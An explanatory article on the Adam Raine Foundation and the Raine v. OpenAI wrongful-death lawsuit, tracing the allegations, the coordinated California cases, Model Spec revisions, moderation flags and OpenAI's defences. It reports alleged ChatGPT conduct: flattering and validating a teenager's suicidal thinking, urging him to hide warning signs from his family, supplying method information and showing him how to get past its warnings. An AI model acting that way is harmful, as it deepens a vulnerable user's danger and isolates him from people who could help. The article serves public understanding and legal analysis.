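# The Adam Raine Foundation and the Raine v. OpenAI Lawsuit

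## Adam Raine's death, the foundation and the course of the lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita in Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 against ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT deepened their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI's design choices made this foreseeable. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The Raines also founded a charity in Adam's name, which warns families about emotional reliance on chatbots.

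*In the United States, anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.*

### Adam and ChatGPT

Adam was the third of four children. In The Adam Raine Foundation's *Adam's Story*, his family remember a joyful boy who threw himself into basketball, Muay Thai, manga and video games, and who often finished a novel a week in the last year of his life. His grades slipped in his early teens, and he had stomach pains that his parents thought might come partly from anxiety. About six months before his death, he moved to online schooling. His grades soon improved, but the change isolated him.

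He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, shortly before that move. By November, according to the complaint, he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. He used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. His parents discovered the conversations only after his death, when they searched his phone. Reading them, they learned that his social anxiety had been far worse than they had realised, and that even everyday talk with people who loved him could feel unbearable.

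Adam's isolation, anxiety and growing reliance on the chatbot came within a few months of one another. The chat logs, which the Raines filed as evidence, are the main record of how these were connected, but the Raines and OpenAI interpret the logs very differently.

### The Adam Raine Foundation

Adam's parents wanted to honour him by helping other families. They say they struggled at first to explain how, until they read his conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Adam Raine Foundation, Adam had "replaced virtually all human friendship and counsel for an AI companion". The foundation now says its primary mission is to teach teenagers and parents about the risks of AI companionship, and to try to change the ability of AI systems to act as a friend or mentor. California law has a similar concept, the "companion chatbot", which it defines as an AI system able to meet a user's social needs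 and sustain a relationship over time. The definition can include general-purpose chatbots.

The foundation also offers financial support to lower-income families who have lost a teenager to suicide. The wording of the offer does not limit it to deaths involving a chatbot, so this part of the work seems closer to the parents' first idea. Adam's younger sister, Ellie, inspired the foundation, whose goals also include legislative change, according to a summary on its website. The family's advocacy has since reached the US Senate and the California legislature, whose September 2026 statute is called Adam's Law.

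Little public information is available about the foundation. *Adam Raine Foundation*, a profile by Holdings, a company that sells banking services to non-profits, lists it as a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charities from federal income tax. The profile dates the tax ruling to June 2025, so the Raines must have set up the foundation within three months of Adam's death and before they sued. The foundation's account of itself does not give the exact founding date.

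The available holdings include no Form 990 for the foundation, the annual return in which larger charities report their income, spending and officers. Very small charities file only a brief electronic notice, so the absence of a return is not a sign of wrongdoing. Nor do the holdings show how much the foundation has raised, how many families it has supported or who sits on its board. Its visible activity is mostly communication: an archive of press coverage and testimony, a mailing list called Adam's Friends, and posts such as *On with Kara Swisher* (2026), about a podcast on the case. The website summary mentions "various services" for families, but it also lists pages called "Ocean View" and "Suites", apparently left over from a website template, so it is weak evidence of actual programmes.

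### The lawyers and the filing

The Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group founded by Meetali Jain, investigated the case in the summer of 2025 and then brought it jointly with Edelson PC, Jay Edelson's law firm. In a petition reproduced with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the group's lawyers wrote that by 14 November 2025 it was "no longer counsel" for the Raines. The lawyers gave no reason. Edelson PC has represented the family alone since then.

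Edelson PC (2026) describes *Raine* as the first wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI. On the same page, the firm also calls it the first against any AI company, which is wrong because the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center had sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14.

On the day of the filing, *The New York Times* published a long report by Kashmir Hill, "A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In", which drew wide attention to the case. OpenAI announced planned changes to ChatGPT the same day. The BBC and the *Los Angeles Times* covered the suit within two days, and in September Adam's parents testified before a Senate committee. Much of the debate since then has been about age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from a device signal to an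 identity check.

The Raines are suing both on their own behalf and as Adam's successors. On their own behalf, they bring a wrongful-death claim, a civil claim by close relatives for their own losses from a death that they say the defendant unlawfully caused. These losses include funeral costs and the financial support Adam would have given his parents as an adult. As his successors, they bring the claims he could have brought had he lived. They named as defendants OpenAI's corporate entities, Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whose identities they did not yet know.

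The complaint relies on two main theories of liability, strict product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a company is responsible for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not the company was careless. The family argue that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Negligence requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so harmed someone to whom it owed a duty of care. The Raines also allege deceptive business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law. Plaintiffs in technology cases often sue over a product's design, partly because Section 230, a US law, generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

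In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint, alleging that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards on self-harm before Adam died. The allegation draws on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI had asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable". OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November, denying liability and pointing to Adam's earlier history and to the crisis resources ChatGPT had given him.

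### Seven more lawsuits and "AI psychosis"

On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California courts. Four concern deaths by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joshua Enneking, whose age the lawyers give as 26 in one place and 32 in another; and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The other three were brought by Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Their lawyers say the harms in these cases include involuntary psychiatric commitment, lost reputation and debt.

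The allegations overlap heavily with the Raines'. All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs blame a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, constant availability and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user when it should not. The one legal difference among the death cases is that the four families who sued in November also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The lawyers' summary does not list this argument for *Raine*.

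Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) uses that medical-sounding term for all seven cases, including the suicides. The more common label, "AI psychosis", is not a formal diagnosis. It refers to delusions or a break with reality that develop or worsen during long exchanges with a chatbot. Psychosis normally covers hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, while these suits mostly describe delusions. The name also suggests that the AI caused the illness, which a plaintiff has to prove.

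Plaintiffs differ in whether they had a psychiatric history. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he brought to it. Other plaintiffs report no psychiatric history. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI estimated about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With hundreds of millions of users, that is a very large number of people, but some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate does not show how many. The psychosis label matters less in *Raine* because the family's case is more about suicidal thinking and dependence than about false beliefs.

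### Coordination with the other cases

On 14 November 2025 the lawyers for the seven new plaintiffs asked for a coordinated proceeding that would include *Raine*. This California procedure puts similar lawsuits from several courts before one judge. The lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would take testimony from at least 20 OpenAI personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and said separate judges might rule differently on the same new questions. They also argued that the timing was ideal because no answer had been filed and no exchange of evidence was under way in any of the cases. In *Raine*, however, OpenAI had already sent the family its requests about the memorial services, and it filed its answer 11 days later.

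In December, the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, had a judge assigned to consider the request for coordination, according to Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son. Edelson PC brought both the Raine and Adams cases. Judge Stephen Murphy ruled for coordination at a hearing on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that one plaintiffs' lawyer had objected.

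Murphy's written order followed on 3 February and covers 12 cases, including *Raine*. The *Daily Journal* reported 13, probably because the petitioners had proposed one more, which Murphy declined to include for lack of proper notice. The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP No. 5431), brings suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties together in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

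Murphy stayed all 12 cases, including the Raines', until a permanent judge took over. The stay barred new motions about evidence and further challenges to the complaints, but the parties still had to confer in good faith over outstanding evidence requests. OpenAI no longer needed to file its own motion for a stay, which was due on 19 February. Murphy recorded the Raines' objection but not their grounds for it. They had sued ten weeks before the next plaintiffs and already had OpenAI's answer to their complaint, so they stood to lose more from a pause than the others did.

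The coordinated lawsuits remain separate, although National Law Review reported the coordination under the title *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raines keep their own claims, lawyers and potential damages. A California appeal court held in 1992, in litigation over some 600 breast-implant cases, that coordinated cases need not go to trial together and that the judge can separate out those with unusual features. The Raines lose control over the pace, because one judge now sets the timetable for everyone, and another family's case could go to trial first. In return, they can share the cost of questioning OpenAI's staff and benefit from evidence that other plaintiffs obtain. A ruling on a shared legal question, good or bad, is likely to affect them whichever case it arises in.

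The proceeding has nearly tripled since then, to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. The family in the title is the Habibs, whose son Mathias died at 15. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in just three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, announced the suit in October alongside two others, whose plaintiffs survived what they call "AI-induced psychosis".

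OpenAI also faces lawsuits outside this proceeding. After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, seven victims' families sued in federal court, alleging that the company failed to alert police to the suspect's account. Students, teachers and others present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits to the states' recently settled claims against Meta.

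No trial date for *Raine* appears to be public, and neither does any choice of the first coordinated cases to be tried.

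## The family's case: how ChatGPT was designed, tested and instructed

No jury has heard the Raines' case yet. The family make it mainly in two documents, Edelson PC's *Complaint* (August 2025) and *First Amended Complaint* (October 2025). They argue in both that GPT-4o worked much as OpenAI had designed it to, and that the design was dangerous for an isolated teenager. They add in the second that OpenAI deliberately removed a protection that might have saved Adam.

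### The claims and what the family want

Both complaints make the same seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death and a "survival action" for Adam's own losses.

California law offers two tests for a defective design, and the Raines say GPT-4o fails both. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The family argue that nobody expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him information about suicide. The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers whether the maker had a safer alternative. The failure-to-warn claims depend on what OpenAI knew, or could have known, about dangers such as emotional dependence. Adam's parents say a proper warning would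 have let them monitor or prevent his use of ChatGPT.

The unfair-competition claim relies partly on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which four other bereaved families later used to argue negligence. The Raines also argue that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, in effect practised psychotherapy on a minor without a licence and without his parents' knowledge.

On Adam's behalf, they seek damages for his suffering before he died, a refund of his ChatGPT Plus subscription, and punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. For themselves, they seek damages for the loss of his companionship and for their financial losses. They leave the amounts to be decided at trial.

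They also want the court to order OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages, and require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors;
- end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of self-harm or suicide, and refuse questions about methods without exception;
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warn users about psychological dependence, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
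- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

In the August complaint, the family also ask for the deletion of models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors without appropriate safeguards, but they don't include this in their closing list of requests.

### From homework to dependence

The family alleges that Adam's path from using ChatGPT for homework to suicide began with features that kept him talking to it. GPT-4o's memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, saved personal details and used them in later conversations. ChatGPT wrote in the first person, used sympathetic phrases such as "I understand", and tended to affirm whatever he wrote. Unlike a friend, it was available at any hour. By the family's account, Adam came to feel a real emotional bond with it. His use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March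 2025, and he was often on it past two in the morning.

The family say ChatGPT then displaced the people who might have helped him. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Later, in what may be the most damaging exchange in either document, Adam wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his intentions and stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden.

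The complaints also describe replies that validated his suicidal thinking. Five days before his death, he told ChatGPT he did not want his parents to blame themselves. It replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The family allege that from January 2025 it also gave him information about suicide methods that it should have refused to provide, sometimes alongside crisis resources. When he uploaded photographs of injuries, it identified a medical emergency but continued the conversation.

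The chat logs show what ChatGPT wrote, but they are weaker evidence that its design caused Adam's dependence, because his anxiety and his move to online schooling could also have led him to rely on it. The family also cannot argue that ChatGPT started his suicidal thoughts, since the amended complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They do not need to, because they claim that the design was a "substantial factor" in his death, which allows for other causes.

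### What OpenAI's monitoring detected

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. This ratio is limited evidence because ChatGPT's replies are usually much longer than a user's messages, and a reply that recommends a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. Briefly's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, a digest of other outlets' coverage, reports "more than 1,200" mentions and says ChatGPT pointed Adam to the 988 crisis line in only 20% of those exchanges. The digest misdates his death by a year, so it is not a strong source.

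The family say OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory also recorded that Adam was 16. Yet the system never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

Other figures in the case are harder to reconcile. The amended complaint gives more than 650 messages a day in one passage and about 300 in others. The larger number probably counts both Adam's and ChatGPT's messages, and the smaller only Adam's. *News Alert* (2025), a summary sheet giving the family's side, puts the share of chats containing self-harm language at 1.6% in January and 17% in April. At 300 chats a day, 17% would be about 50 a day, far more than 20-odd flags a week. Either the monitoring missed most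 of these chats or the lawyers used a much broader measure.

If OpenAI's systems recognised the danger, then the harm was foreseeable and the company had the means to build a safer product. Ignoring known warnings would also support the family's claim for punitive damages, which alleges "conscious disregard" of users' safety. But the family do not explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers may have run Adam's logs through it after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what the company knew at the time.

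The family say the final photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations, but OpenAI's monitoring scored it 0% for self-harm risk. That score supports a claim that the monitoring was defective, but makes it harder to argue that OpenAI detected the danger that night and ignored it.

The family argue that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and refused to make Adam an image of a public figure, though it offered him other help. These examples prove that OpenAI could block particular outputs, but not that it could reliably recognise a suicidal user, which is harder than recognising a request for a book. The company's treatment of threats to other people may be a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. The team can ban accounts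 or refer imminent threats to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Since it had people reviewing threats to others, the family can ask why nobody reviewed Adam's conversations.

### The launch of GPT-4o and the case against Altman

The Raines allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Early coverage, such as the Los Angeles Times (2025), mostly repeated this from the complaint, which itself relies on earlier press reports. The complaint quotes an unnamed employee who said colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. It also quotes members of OpenAI's preparedness team, who called the testing "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". Two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and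 Jan Leike, resigned within days of the launch, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

This is good evidence of a hurried launch, but it is only loosely connected to Adam's death. The preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives cyberattacks and bioweapons as examples and lists tests of answers about suicide separately. A rushed assessment of catastrophic risks does not show that OpenAI did too little to test answers about suicide. The same post mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launch, so the model Adam confided in during 2025 probably differed somewhat from the one OpenAI tested that week.

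The family have more relevant evidence in the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which OpenAI published in August 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-message tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The family infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages, although it had designed the model for long conversations. The multi-round tests may also have been harder in other ways, so the lower score does not measure how often real conversations went wrong. But the tests do concern the harm at issue, and OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges.

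The family include Altman in every claim except unfair competition, and their case against him depends heavily on the launch. A chief executive is not personally liable for everything his company does, so the Raines have to show that he took part in the wrongdoing himself. They allege that he moved the launch date, knew the testing was inadequate, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The last allegation is the most serious, but the complaint names no employee and cites no document for it.

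### The October amendment and the Model Spec

In their original complaint, the family had already criticised the Model Spec as contradictory. They said OpenAI had told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and never ask users to clarify their intent, and they blamed the contradiction on the rushed launch. Part of this does not fit the dates, because the instruction not to ask about intent appears in the February 2025 version, after the launch, in a passage on illicit behaviour. In the May 2024 version, OpenAI had told the assistant to ask clarifying questions when a request was unclear.

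In October the family made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI had twice removed protections against self-harm conversations. They compared OpenAI's 2022 guidelines for ChatGPT with its *Model Spec* (2024), published five days before GPT-4o's launch, and its *Model Spec* (2025), published two months before Adam died.

| Text | On self-harm | On staying in the conversation | The family's reading |
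|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Nothing in the passage the family quote | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | A rule: the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | A default: it "should not change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI replaced refusal with engagement |
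| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same ban, now under "Take extra care in risky situations" | User-level guidance: "never change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI stopped treating suicide as disallowed content |

The family reads the 2022 text more broadly than it is worded. The text covers requests for harmful content, and a teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is not obviously making one. OpenAI also says it has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. If so, ChatGPT had stopped flatly refusing long before May 2024. But OpenAI made that statement on the day the Raines sued, and only its older training guidelines could confirm it.

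The 2024 text is also a weaker basis for the claim that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. It was a first draft, which OpenAI meant as guidance for the researchers and data labellers who produce training examples. OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from earlier training documents. The family also call staying in the conversation the "primary directive", but OpenAI made it a default that users and developers could override, unlike the rule against encouraging self-harm.

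The February 2025 revision also kept that ban. *News Alert* misdescribes the text when it states that ChatGPT could help with suicide as long as death was not imminent. OpenAI's own example of a good answer to a question about suicide methods is a refusal with a crisis line. The family are more careful in the amended complaint, where they concede that the ban remained but say OpenAI knew it did not work.

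The stronger version of the family's argument is about how the instructions combine. In both versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI gave an example of a suicidal user and marked as wrong a reply that declined to discuss suicide and changed the subject. If safeguards weaken over a long conversation, an instruction never to leave the conversation keeps a suicidal user talking to a model that is becoming less safe. The family cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT instead immediately tell the user that it is not human and send them to someone they trust or to 988.

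The replies Adam allegedly received broke the Model Spec, because OpenAI had also instructed the assistant not to normalise harmful behaviour. That makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT was following instructions, but it helps the ordinary product claim, since a product that does not meet its maker's own standard looks defective.

The amendment added no new claim, but it changed what the family say about OpenAI's state of mind. They now allege that OpenAI knowingly removed a safeguard to keep users talking, which goes beyond carelessly rushing its tests and missing a danger. TIME (2025) reported that this shift from "reckless indifference" to intentional misconduct could raise the damages, but that the family's lawyers would have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The family allege that OpenAI relaxed the safeguards intentionally, not that it wanted Adam to die.

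The family has little direct evidence of that state of mind so far. They allege "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024. They also say Adam's use soared after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 in April. But his use had been growing since December, and a new Model Spec does not change a model until OpenAI trains the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gave other reasons for the revision, citing customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, and said guardrails remained in place.

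### Sycophancy and the pursuit of approval

To support their claim that GPT-4o flattered its users, the Raines quote OpenAI's statement that the model had "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The statement comes from *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and concerns an update that Adam never used, because OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025, 13 days after he died. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored the previous version, which it described as "more balanced" and which may be the one Adam was using in his last weeks.

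OpenAI's longer account of the episode helps the family's case more than the line they quote. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made the problem worse. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because trial users liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Those discussions suggest that OpenAI knew about the problem before the April update, and possibly while Adam was alive.

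*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring 2025 model, but the company overruled them when tests showed users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. This also seems to be about the April update. Altman and other leaders had received an earlier warning in March 2025, when a wave of emails came from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The emails were a sign of intense attachment, but the report does not show that they were about suicide.

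The motive is harder to establish. In a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology accused AI companies of racing to "monetize user attention and intimacy". But Adam paid a flat monthly fee, so OpenAI earned nothing directly from his extra hours. The company could still benefit if heavy users were more likely to keep subscribing, and growing use might attract investors. OpenAI denies that holding people's attention is its goal.

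A model can become sycophantic even if nobody intends it. This is a central problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. People usually approve of replies that help them, as when a student gets a correct explanation. But someone in despair may prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that urges them to tell their mother. If training rewards approval, the model learns to give the reply that agrees, even if the other would do more good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affects the whole industry and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies train models.

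Training for approval could therefore explain why ChatGPT validated Adam's despair. It explains less convincingly why ChatGPT provided information about methods, which OpenAI says it trained its models to refuse. That looks more like a failure of the refusal training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also distinguishes the two problems. The company describes its safety measures for suicide and self-harm as longstanding, but says it is only now adding emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

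Public evidence shows that training a model on user approval can make it more sycophantic, and that OpenAI once released such a model despite some testers' doubts. To connect this to Adam, the family would need the training records for the versions he used, including how much weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings. The moderation system's original logs would show whether it flagged his messages at the time and whether any employee saw them. Drafts of the Model Spec and related messages could show why OpenAI changed its guidance on self-harm. Altman's correspondence from spring 2024 could show whether anyone asked him for more time.

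## OpenAI's defence and the questions the court must decide

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI argues that Adam was already in serious danger when he began using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help. A jury would decide most of these factual questions. OpenAI also raises legal defences that a judge could accept before trial, which could defeat some of the family's claims regardless of what is in the chat logs.

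### OpenAI's answer and the family's replies

OpenAI says in its court filing that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Metz, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*). A month earlier, Adam's father had told US senators in written answers that ChatGPT often discussed suicide at length without offering any help, showed Adam how to get past its warnings when they did appear, and eventually stopped giving them (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

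Both accounts could be true. The family's lawyers count 377 messages flagged for self-harm, so 100 referrals would be about one for every four flagged messages. The total also leaves out what ChatGPT wrote next, and a helpline number does little good if the following reply encourages secrecy. Repeated referrals also make it harder for OpenAI to call the danger unforeseeable, because ChatGPT was responding to signs of it.

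OpenAI also argues that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts and other serious risk factors for several years before he used it. The family contends, as Raine told the senators, that ChatGPT encouraged his son's suicidal thinking by constantly validating it and cut him off from people who could have helped.

According to OpenAI, Adam also said he had got detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI system and at least one website. That weakens the claim that he depended on ChatGPT for information. It matters less to the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his distress from his family, which a website could not have done in the same way. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied in general terms that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

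In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blames Adam's death partly on the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". It says he told ChatGPT that in his last weeks he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they ignored him. Matthew Raine told the senators that the death was a complete shock, and that Adam's friends at first thought the news was a prank. He blames ChatGPT for discouraging his son from confiding in his parents.

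OpenAI cites Adam's own account as evidence for this. A depressed teenager may mistake a distracted reply for indifference, or think he has given a clear signal when nobody has noticed it. Testimony from the people he had in mind would help settle this. Jurors will probably hear Adam's account in any case, because California's Evidence Code lets a defendant in a wrongful-death case use the dead person's statements against the family.

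OpenAI also objects to how the family quoted the chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company called the quotations "selective portions" that needed more context, and said it had filed the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. That makes it harder to suggest the family is hiding something, though the fuller record could still help either side. Edelson says OpenAI has no explanation for ChatGPT's replies in the last hours of Adam's life.

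OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough mental-health testing before release, according to an NBC News report, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Edelson says the company rushed the model out without full testing. The test records should show who is right.

### Did ChatGPT cause Adam's death?

The family must prove that OpenAI's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. Conduct generally does not meet this test if the same harm would have happened without it, so OpenAI's strongest argument is that Adam would have died anyway.

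Chat logs cannot prove what would have happened without ChatGPT, but psychiatric experts could compare Adam's condition before and after he began confiding in it, using medical and school records and the accounts of people who knew him. Evidence that his suicidal thinking had been stable for years and worsened as his use grew would support the family, while evidence that it was already worsening in the summer of 2024 would support OpenAI.

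California courts have sometimes treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it ends an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person could still understand and control the act. The defendant can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the family need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

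*Tate* is a problem for the Raines because they describe weeks of planning in their complaint, and OpenAI could cite this as evidence that Adam remained in control. An expert might answer that a severely depressed 16-year-old can plan a suicide and still be unable to resist the impulse. The October amendment does not clearly bring the family under the more generous rule, because they allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened safeguards, not that it meant to distress Adam.

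The family have a better argument if OpenAI had a duty to protect Adam from suicide. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for the suicide of a patient it knew to be at risk. The patient's suicide would not break the chain of causation, because it was the harm the hospital was supposed to guard against. Twenty years later, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the same court declined to hold that church counsellors who were not therapists had a duty to prevent suicide.

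OpenAI's position is closer to the church's than to the hospital's, since it never took Adam into its care. But the Raines say its product encouraged him, which goes beyond failing to rescue him. None of these three cases concerned a defective product, so the judge will also have to decide how far they apply to the strict-liability claims.

Adam's history therefore helps both sides. It is more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but if OpenAI knew about his history, the harm was also more foreseeable. California law does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable. In a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be harder to argue about Adam, who discussed suicide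 with ChatGPT repeatedly. Even so, the family have to show that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages at the time.

### Misuse and the terms of service

OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent, and banned using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Users also had to accept that they used ChatGPT at their "sole risk". Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

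Misuse is hard to prove as a complete defence to a product claim in California. Under the standard jury instruction, the misuse must be so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and jurors must be able to treat it as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI had rules, tests and automatic messages about self-harm, so it clearly expected some users to raise the subject. Its ban on such use gave the family further evidence that OpenAI foresaw it.

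A weaker version of the defence could still reduce the damages. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, and since 1978 they have been able to do this in strict-liability cases too. Jurors in this case would judge Adam by what a reasonably careful person of his age and experience would have done, and they could also assign shares of responsibility to other people. For harms such as the loss of companionship, each defendant normally pays only its own share. If jurors put 40% of the responsibility elsewhere, OpenAI would pay 60% of that part of the award.

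The terms are unlikely to bar the case outright. California's Family Code lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies before then, the heirs or personal representative can cancel instead, so the Raines could probably cancel Adam's agreement, including its limit on liability. OpenAI might answer that Adam had already benefited from the service, and federal judges have held teenagers to Facebook's terms when they kept using the site. But Adam's use has ended, and his parents are not trying to keep any benefit.

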